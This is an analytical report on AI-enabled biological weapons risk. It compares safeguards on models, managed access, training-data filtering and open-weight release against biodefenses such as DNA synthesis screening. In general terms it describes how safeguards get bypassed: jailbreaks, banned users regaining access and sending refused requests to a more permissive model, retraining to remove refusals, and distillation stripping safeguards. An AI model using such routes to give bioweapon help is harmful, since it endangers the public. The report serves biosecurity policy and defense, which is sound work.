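# AI and Biological Weapons Risk: Restricting AI Capabilities or Building Biodefenses

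## The choice, and how much AI adds to the danger

A biological weapon is a pathogen or toxin released to harm people, animals or crops. Attacks are rare. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest case in modern US history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Two kinds of AI could make attacks more common or deadlier. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain, plan and troubleshoot laboratory work. Specialized biological models learn from protein or genome sequences and predict or design biological molecules. Both also help people make medicines, so limiting them can hinder that work.

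Governments, funders and AI companies have to divide money, staff and political attention between keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them and protecting society from pathogens from any source.

### From intent to illness

A deliberate pandemic requires a chain of events, and each countermeasure acts on one or two of them. An accidental pandemic requires no intent and starts at the production step, in a laboratory doing ordinary work.

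| Link | What has to happen | Measures that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone wants to cause an outbreak | Policing, intelligence, defenses good enough to make an attack look pointless |
| Knowledge | They learn what to do and how | Model safeguards, managed access, limits on training data |
| Materials | They obtain DNA, equipment and supplies | Synthesis screening, controls on benchtop synthesizers |
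| Production | They make a working pathogen | Laboratory safety rules, oversight of automated laboratories |
| Release | They expose people to it | Policing and intelligence |
| Spread | It passes from person to person | Metagenomic sequencing to spot it, masks and far-UVC to slow it |
| Illness | Infected people fall sick and die | Medical countermeasures |

People who put restriction first want to keep attackers from getting the knowledge they need, because defenses take years to build and a single successful attack could kill millions. People who put defense first expect knowledge and models to spread whatever companies do, and would rather pay for protection that works against any pathogen. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's d/acc program for speeding up defensive technologies takes this approach. People who want both think that every layer of protection will miss some attacks, and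 that several imperfect layers stop more attacks than one good one.

Few people favor only restricting AI or only building biodefenses. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI, but in the same interview he proposed leaving the microbiology of infectious disease out of training data altogether. Much of the disagreement is about degree, above all how much AI helps people learn how to make a biological weapon and then produce it. If AI hardly helps, restricting models would do little to reduce the risk.

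### The marginal-risk test

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for assessing marginal risk, the danger that a technology adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. Their framework has become the standard approach. An assessor names the threat, estimates the risk without the model, accounts for existing defenses, looks for evidence that the model increases the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the increase, and states the assumptions. By this test, a chatbot that repeats a textbook available in a library adds almost no risk. Aidan Peppin and colleagues applied the same reasoning to biology in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They judged the available studies to be early, often speculative and weak in method, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate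 risk.

How much danger a model appears to add depends heavily on what it is compared with. Most researchers compare a model with the internet. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection instead compared an early version of its Beam model with Kimi K3, a rival model already in use, to see which gave novices more help in writing a plan to reconstruct a virus. That comparison is reasonable for judging one release, but a series of models could each pass it by being only slightly more helpful than the last, while the total help keeps growing. The trial was also too small to settle much. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score, nobody did any laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant.

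The main reason to expect AI to add little risk is that making a biological weapon may depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill and judgment that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. If would-be attackers lack this knowledge more than they lack facts, a better source of facts would help them little.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors work at SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk. They estimate that a beginner needs days under supervision, or weeks alone, to learn manual techniques, and weeks to months to run a documented procedure reliably, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has written up takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only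 the easier skills. Their argument depends on that last claim, but their counts of biology graduates and high-school competitors show only that many people learn basic skills, mostly with teachers.

Automation could also reduce the skill people need. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. The person making the request needs less expertise, but people still had to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies and step in when equipment failed.

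### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers off. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions across eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that together model the reconstruction of a virus. Their only training was in safety and, in a four-hour course, how to use LLMs. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

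Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed all three, against five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is well within chance.

Beyond that headline result, the LLM group did somewhat better. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that LLM access multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data best fit a modest benefit, but a slight handicap is also possible, and a benefit above about 2.6-fold is unlikely for these models and these users.

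The two groups had only nine completions between them, so the main comparison could miss a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. "No significant difference" therefore means that the trial found no large effect, which is weaker than finding no effect. The trial also gave participants their equipment and materials and tested the tasks separately, so it did not measure whether anyone could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project.

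The trial partly supports both sides of the argument over tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a chatbot, although the researchers had expected that task to depend on mentoring. Most people in both groups failed at assembling DNA and at producing the virus. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, as one would expect if part of the skill has to be learned by watching.

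*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, complicates this result. It re-examined the transcripts for one step in the DNA task, choosing the right pieces and method, which people do entirely at a computer. Of the 60 LLM users who reached that step, 56 were originally coded as choosing correctly. Laboratory notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces and another four the wrong method. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. Bad advice therefore accounted for some of the failures that had looked like poor lab technique, and the 2026 models the team tested no longer make several of the mistakes. The 41% probably overstates how well novices in general would do, since those who chose correctly may also have been more able. Even so, the analysis is a good reason not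 to assume that the 2025 result holds for current models.

### Why the computer tests look so different

AI had already outscored experts on written tests before the trial began. Questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test are about why a particular virology experiment went wrong, and often include a photograph. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to a commentary from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, by one of the trial's co-authors. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the leading model's score as 43.8% and the virologists' as 22.1%.

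LLMs help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices with and without LLMs on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with an expert baseline, novices with LLMs outperformed experts who had only the internet.

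These findings are compatible with the trial. Experts wrote the test questions and included the relevant details, while a beginner at the bench may not know which details matter or that the model's answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, and heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users. The tests roughly measure how much help is available, while the trial measured how much of it beginners could use in the summer of 2025. That gap could close as models make fewer errors or as ordinary people get better at using them.

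### Novices or experts

All the figures so far for laboratory work concern beginners. Richard Moulange, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people in the middle of the skill range are a greater worry because they gain the most from AI. In his view, complete beginners fail even with good advice, while large state programs can already succeed without it, as the Soviet program very likely did when it produced smallpox in quantity. A trained biologist working outside their own specialty can benefit from advice and has the skill to use it, much as coding assistants help programmers more than people who have never programmed. Moulange suspects that companies chose to study novices partly because undergraduates are plentiful and cheap to recruit.

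He has some evidence from Anthropic's own tests on people with PhDs. By his account, the group using Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the group without AI, the group using Claude Opus 4 did noticeably better, and by late 2025 the group using Opus 4.5 came close to the company's threshold for concern. The samples were small. For harder projects, only top laboratories or states would be close enough to success for advice to matter.

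The argument for watching novices anyway is that there are so many of them. A group's share of the danger is roughly the number of people in it, times the fraction who would try, times their chance of success, times the harm if they succeed. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, and almost none of them attack anyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give expert ability to the much larger population of malicious but otherwise average people. On the 2025 evidence, such people were still very unlikely to succeed even with AI, which favors Moulange's ordering for now. Testing Moulange's claim properly would require a trial with skilled participants. METR warns that such trials will be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define.

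This dispute matters for judging what restrictions can achieve, because a filter that stops a beginner's crude question may do little to stop a trained biologist whose questions look like ordinary research.

### Models that design biology

Chatbots mostly help people do what someone has done before. Specialized biological models raise a different worry, that someone could use them to design a pathogen worse than any in nature. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a US National Academies report, found that existing tools could design relatively simple things such as individual proteins, including toxins, and could help somewhat with modifying known pathogens. It found no tool able to design a new virus from scratch.

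The main obstacle was a lack of data. A model cannot learn what makes a virus spread between people unless someone has measured it across many viruses, and those datasets barely exist. The committee therefore recommended an "if-then" approach, which ties restrictions to evidence. It involves watching for particular datasets as well as model capabilities, then reassessing the risk and acting if one appears.

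Part of that assessment was out of date within months. Designing a working virus genome with AI was hypothetical until September 2025, when researchers reported that they had used Evo and Evo 2, models trained on DNA, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory, according to Chan and colleagues. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that the most unusual one differed by about 7% from anything known in nature and that some outperformed the best natural versions.

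AI still appears to be far from designing a human pandemic virus. The researchers started from a small and thoroughly studied virus, and Chan and colleagues cite later work showing that Evo 2's working designs stay close to known sequences. A virus that threatens people would also have to infect human cells, evade immunity and pass from person to person, and data on these traits is scarce. As of Chan and colleagues' September 2026 review, nobody had published a study that used AI to design a new human pathogen and then tested it. Under an if-then approach, one condition has been met for the simplest viruses, which supports closer control of data on human viruses more than it supports restricting biological models in general.

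### What forecasters think, and what it is worth

Experts' level of concern has changed with each kind of evidence. In 2023, students in an MIT class took less than an hour to get chatbots to name candidate pandemic pathogens and suggest ways to acquire them. Controlled studies then reduced the concern. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4, and RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without an LLM. By 2025, the benchmark scores had raised concern again.

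That year, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reported a survey of 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters on the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median forecast was 0.3% at baseline, 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). That last figure fell to 0.4% if companies kept models proprietary and hardened them against misuse and the law required synthesis screening. These safeguards act early in the chain, so the forecasts don't measure what detection or vaccines would achieve.

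Most participants expected AI to reach the virology milestone after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio checked, o3 had already reached it.

Taken literally, the survey then implied a risk of about 1.5%. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, before the results of the Active Site trial were out, the median estimate for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The panels and the exact definitions differed, but people seem to be less alarmed by a benchmark result when it arrives than they said they would be. The panel expected 27% of the trial's LLM group to finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Of the 65 who answered again after the results came out, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to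 0.2%.

The same panel makes it possible to put a rough price on what AI might add. Parry and colleagues asked what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial found 25% of the LLM group succeeding and 5% of the internet group, a fivefold uplift. The median answer was 0.7% a year, up from 0.3%. If such an outbreak costs $1 trillion, the added expected loss is

(0.007 − 0.003) × $1 trillion = $4 billion a year.

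On those assumptions, a measure that removed all of the added risk and had no other effect would be worth up to $4 billion a year, and one that removed half of it would be worth up to $2 billion.

Each input is uncertain. A fivefold uplift is well outside the range consistent with the 2025 trial, and the panel expected the LLM group's success rate to reach only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, though forecasters in this field have underestimated AI before. The baseline is not a forecast of terrorism alone, because "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents. Answers also varied widely, with the middle half in the first round running from 0.005% to 1%. At $1 trillion per outbreak, that range gives an expected loss of $50 million to $10 billion a year before any fivefold uplift.

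The assumed cost matters even more. The panel defines a major outbreak as one that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, so $1 trillion is closer to a minimum than an average. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a different method and arrives at about $100 billion a year, with AI raising the yearly risk of an epidemic started by a lone actor from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase is only about twice the panel's, so the rest of the difference comes from the assumed size of the disaster. With that increase in risk, $100 billion a year implies a loss of roughly $12 trillion per epidemic.

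## Restricting models, access and training data

AI companies can limit biological misuse by filtering a model's outputs for all users, reserving its strongest abilities for vetted users, or leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Each of these hinders legitimate research to some degree, because a vaccine developer and an attacker may ask the same question about how a virus evades immunity.

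### Safeguards on general models

Anthropic sets capability thresholds, which are abilities that would require stronger safeguards for a model. One biological threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Under the policy in force in 2025, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards if a model crossed a threshold, or if it could not yet show that the model was well below one.

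In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had expected a model released soon after Claude Sonnet 3.7 might need the protections, and that activating them early let its staff test and refine them first. The company could also relax them later if Opus 4 turned out to be safe. The argument is that an unnecessary filter inconveniences some biologists for a while, but a filter added after an attack would be too late to prevent it. Judging by the Active Site trial that summer, the protections against beginners probably came before they were needed.

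Opus 4's filters are classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful content. They use some extra computing power and occasionally block harmless questions. Anthropic also monitors use afterwards and pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. It wants to prevent sustained help with a weapons project, and accepts that users will still find single facts available elsewhere. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the parameters that would let a thief run it without filters. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which gives staff time to notice someone copying a file as large as the weights.

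Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how the filters performed in five biological cases. The users were working scientists whose accounts evaded the company's ban on use from certain countries. Anthropic does not name them or claim that any of them intended harm.

In two cases the filters worked on the topics they were built for. They blocked a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus spread better and evade immunity. A researcher planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judges that this help was mostly clerical. But the grant application had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists. The platform's operator regained access within days of a ban and used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would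 refuse.

The classifier blocked little of the other three projects. In one, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and the classifier let it through because it proposed weakening a virus. The other two projects involved venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or poisons. The classifier was designed to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and it did not cover this work. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably judge intent in such areas, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users.

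These cases only weakly support Richard Moulange's view that skilled people deserve more attention than beginners. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and outsiders cannot check the anonymous accounts. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

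Outside testing can find faults before a model is released. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether OpenAI's model would help someone evade the checks on DNA orders. With its classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas previous test versions had refused them all. OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request, and released the model on November 17. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in a backup layer. That layer matters because a jailbreak can defeat the classifiers, and a company may switch them off for trusted customers. With every biological safeguard removed, the model scored 69.8% on the same test, which gives some idea of what someone would gain by stealing it.

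### What one company can promise

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, explains that total risk depends on many developers. It says that if a careful company paused while others carried on with weak protections, those others would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field.

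The policy now lists Anthropic's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people who have basic training, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to create a new weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. For these models, Anthropic recommends that the industry use safeguards that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to defeat, but it promises only to extend its own protections, at least as strong as ASL-3, to more uses.

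The reasoning about total risk is sound, but every developer could use it to excuse doing less. A company can also rewrite its own rules. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the month it activated the protections, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

Binding rules for all large developers would address both problems. In its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), Anthropic proposes that governments require developers to test their models for four catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and publish the results. Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days and regularly engage an independent evaluator. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or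 spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These thresholds would exclude most academic groups that build specialized biological models.

Under the framework, an agency trying to block a dangerous model could fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court, or let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk.

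Half of the framework concerns resilience, which includes defenses against cyberattacks as well as synthesis screening, outbreak detection, protective equipment, cleaner air and medical countermeasures. Anthropic argues that the biological measures take years to build and also help against natural outbreaks. So Anthropic, which itself sells restricted models, does not expect restriction to be enough, but it does not propose how to divide a budget between restriction and resilience.

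### Managed access

OpenAI already offers a biology model only to vetted customers. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the model in April for qualified businesses in the United States, with Amgen and Moderna among the early customers. Applicants must show that they do legitimate research with a public benefit, have rules against misuse and can keep the model secure.

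In return, they get a model that answers more questions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the June version is trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a weapon. It also runs without the automatic real-time blocking that OpenAI uses on its widely available flagship models. OpenAI instead vets customers, monitors for misuse and withdraws access. The model is only modestly more capable than the general GPT-5.5. It scored 53.3% on troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures, compared with 44.1% for GPT-5.5, and did slightly worse on a virology test. Many researchers may value the fewer refusals more than the extra ability.

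Applying for access is easier for large drug companies, which have staff to handle security reviews, than for academic laboratories. Academic laboratories waited until October 15, 2026, when OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* limits that plan to laboratories at US universities and does not let them connect the model to their own software. Organizations elsewhere need a business agreement. OpenAI has also split access into two tiers and requires a further review for the more powerful one.

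Managed access fails when an approved user misuses the model or lets someone else use it. Without real-time blocking, OpenAI would probably find out only afterwards. The system card does not include the number of rejected applications or withdrawn approvals, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the vetting is. Anthropic's cases show how hard vetting can be, since credible scientists were doing work with both medical and military uses. Monitoring also requires the AI company to keep some record of what users do, and firms with valuable trade secrets may resist this.

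Vetting users is harder still for specialized biological models. A chatbot company can screen a huge number of users through one service, but many biological design tools come from university groups that publish their code and have no staff to check who downloads it. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink, then a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, argued that such tools increase the harm that skilled people could do, while language models mainly increase the number of people able to cause harm.

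The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biosecurity, has explored how developers of design tools might control access. Its report *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (2023) described access controls as an idea that needed more research. In its later work, the organization favors stricter checks for riskier tools. That would leave most tools open, but someone would have to assess each tool and pay for the vetting.

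### The AlphaFold 3 dispute

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. When *Nature* published the work in May 2024, the companies withheld the code and the trained weights. Scientists could instead use a website that limited the number of daily predictions and the choice of molecules.

DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli said the company wanted to give scientists access without compromising Isomorphic's drug-discovery business. DeepMind had also consulted outside experts on biosecurity risks, and *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said the journal considers biosecurity when deciding whether authors may withhold code. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter objecting that nobody could properly test or build on the results, and that *Nature* had departed from its own rules on sharing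 code.

DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months, and did so in November 2024. It gave the weights only to academics who applied and agreed to non-commercial terms. By then other groups had nearly caught up. The Chinese company Baidu and the US startup Chai Discovery released similar models in August and September, and an MIT team released Boltz-1, free for commercial use, in November.

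The restriction therefore lasted only a few months. The published paper described the method in detail, and much of the essential training data came from a public archive of protein structures. A developer who wanted to withhold a dangerous capability for longer would have to keep the method secret or control data that others could not easily replace. The dispute is less informative about cases where safety is the main reason for secrecy, because AlphaFold 3's commercial value gave rivals a strong reason to copy it.

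Many protein designers think controlling the models is the wrong approach. In March 2024 more than 90 scientists, including David Baker of the University of Washington, signed commitments called Responsible AI x Biodesign. They promised to assess the risks of their work, report concerns and buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. They believe the benefits of current protein-design tools far outweigh the potential for harm. They also think a design is harmless until someone makes the molecule, so it is better to control DNA orders.

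That argument is strong as long as screening catches AI designs and attackers have to buy DNA rather than make it themselves. The signatories also have a professional interest in open tools, and their commitments bind only those who choose to sign.

### Limits on training data

AlphaFold 3 was easy to copy partly because the data was public. The National Academies found that data on what makes a virus dangerous to people is much scarcer. Controlling that data might therefore work better. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) mentions that more than 100 scientists called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used to train AI.

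In *AI and biosecurity* (2024), Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed that governments require safety evaluations of biological models trained with very large computing resources or especially sensitive data. The center's researchers have since backed grading data by risk, much as regulators grade laboratories. Most biological data would stay open, and the strictest controls would cover a small amount of new data, such as measurements linking changes in a virus to how well it spreads. Approved scientists would study that data on secure computers.

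Such a rule would slow some vaccine and surveillance research, which uses the same measurements. It also could not remove copies of data that people have already downloaded. It would help most if governments and funders adopted it before laboratories produced the large datasets that a dangerous model would need.

Developers can also voluntarily leave material out of training. The makers of Evo 2, the DNA model used to design bacterial viruses, excluded viruses that infect animals and plants. Later tests showed that outsiders could partly undo the effect by retraining the model.

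Filtering has held up better in a language model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed. The filtered models did much worse on questions about such threats and about as well on everything else. The team then retrained them on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. Filtering withstood this retraining more than ten times as well as earlier methods that try to suppress knowledge after training, and it added less than 1% to the computing required.

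The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, so filtering protects less when a model can search the internet. The models were also small, and a much larger one might infer some of the removed information from the general biology left in its training data. Removing more would help, but David Manheim's proposal to leave out the microbiology of infectious disease altogether would also make a model less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers. Narrow filtering seems worthwhile for open-weight models, because their developers cannot monitor users or correct a mistake after release.

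### Once a model can be downloaded

Advocates of open-weight models argue that restrictions cannot work for long. Once someone can download a comparable model, filtering a commercial chatbot or vetting its customers mainly burdens honest users. A developer cannot recall a released model, and anyone who has the weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Users don't need to download a model if another company's safeguards are weaker, as shown by the platform that sent refused requests to a competitor. Open models also let universities and poorer countries do research without asking a US company for permission.

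As of late 2026, open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months on a general measure of ability. The lag in biology may be longer or shorter.

Developers vary in how much they do about biological risk before releasing weights. In 2025, OpenAI filtered some hazardous material from the training data of its gpt-oss models, then tried to make a copy as dangerous in biology as it could. That copy stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk and was only slightly more capable than existing open models. The test was reasonable evidence for one release, but like Reflection's comparison with Kimi K3, it measured the added risk relative to models that had already been released.

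In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its work, reports that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contain little biology, and that the original's safeguards do not carry over. Restricting biological questions alone may therefore not keep biological ability out of copies. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

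Supporters of restriction reply that delay has value even if it is short. The forecasts in the previous section allow a rough estimate. If a fivefold uplift adds $4 billion a year in expected losses, keeping it from everyone for three months is worth

$4 billion × 3/12 = $1 billion.

At the Centre for the Governance of AI's estimate of $100 billion a year, the same three-month delay is worth $25 billion. Both figures assume that the restriction works perfectly until an open model catches up. The benefit comes once for each new level of ability, so developers would have to restrict each generation of models to keep getting it. Delay is worth more if governments use the time to build defenses that still work after the models spread; otherwise, it only postpones the same risk by three months.

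### The withdrawal of Fable

Governments can also restrict a model suddenly, as the US government did in 2026 with Anthropic's Fable. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* recounts what happened. Two months earlier, Anthropic had given selected companies and agencies early access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software weaknesses, so they could fix their systems first. When it released Fable to the public, officials feared that users could bypass the safeguards and gain abilities similar to those of Mythos. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using Fable, and the company withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them, and public access returned.

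The concern was about cyberattacks, but SecureBio expects a similar scramble over biology unless governments prepare. Officials would find a biological threat harder to judge, because tests on a computer reveal less about biological danger than about hacking ability. Suddenly withdrawing the model would also interrupt medical research that had come to depend on it.

SecureBio wants independent evaluators to have meaningful access to new models and to use standard tests. It also wants a national rule that keeps advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. It would require independent biological testing for any model the government buys or uses, and would protect developers from some legal liability if they submit to testing and fix the problems found. Under the June 2026 US order on model review, developers take part voluntarily. The order can give officials and willing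 companies a regular way to discuss a risky release, but it does not cover a developer that declines or a foreign developer that has already published its model's weights.

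## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who gets around every restriction on AI models still needs materials. In synthesis screening, a company that sells synthetic DNA or RNA checks what was ordered and who ordered it before making or shipping anything. The check works the same way whether the buyer planned the project with a commercial chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook.

People who disagree about restricting AI tend to agree about screening. Those who favor restriction like that it keeps attackers from something they need, and those who would rather build defenses like that it leaves AI models open. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to mandate screening for synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic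 Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), Nobel laureates, national security experts from both parties and leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed.

The AI companies gave up little by signing. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that the duties in the letter would fall on DNA companies, not AI developers. The DNA companies had a commercial reason to sign, since a law would also bind competitors who save money by not screening.

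### From order to shipment

A customer sends a supplier a sequence of nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. Software compares it with sequences of concern, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks the customer, typically by looking at their employer and publications and searching for their name on sanctions lists.

A match does not show that the customer is dangerous. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention built a synthetic Ebola virus to find out faster whether treatments worked, and vaccine developers often order DNA from pathogens. So when the software flags an order, someone at the supplier has to find out what it is for, and then fill it, refuse it or report it to the authorities. The supplier keeps a record in case investigators need to trace the DNA.

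Screening software is cheap, and some of it is free, but checking customers costs more. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), which staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer. An AI-assisted check in the same study cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders once, the human check would add 7% to 20% to the price and the AI-assisted check less than 2%.

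Even a small cost is hard for a company to justify when it gets nothing in return. If a supplier sends DNA to an attacker, the public bears the harm, and without good records nobody may be able to trace the DNA back to the supplier. Many suppliers have screened voluntarily for more than a decade through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but others have not. The IFP paper describes ordering a short fragment of the Ebola genome, which was shipped to a co-working office without anyone asking a question.

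### US policy from 2023 to 2026

The US government first issued screening guidance in 2010, as a voluntary best practice (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, signed in October 2023, tied screening to federal research money. The framework that followed in April 2024 required scientists with federal life-science grants to buy from suppliers that said they screened orders. Its first stage was due to take effect on April 26, 2025.

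Nine days after that date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked for enforcement in place of suppliers' own assurances, and for a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that sharing is needed because a buyer can divide a dangerous order among several companies, none of which sees the whole. She proposes that an independent body collect suppliers' reports and look for split orders, so that no company sees a rival's orders.

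The replacement, NSTM-6, came out 15 months late, on November 5, 2026. It takes effect in phases, the last in October 2027.

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Length that requires a check | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Evidence that a supplier screens | The supplier's own statement | Use of a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
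| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules for selling them | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

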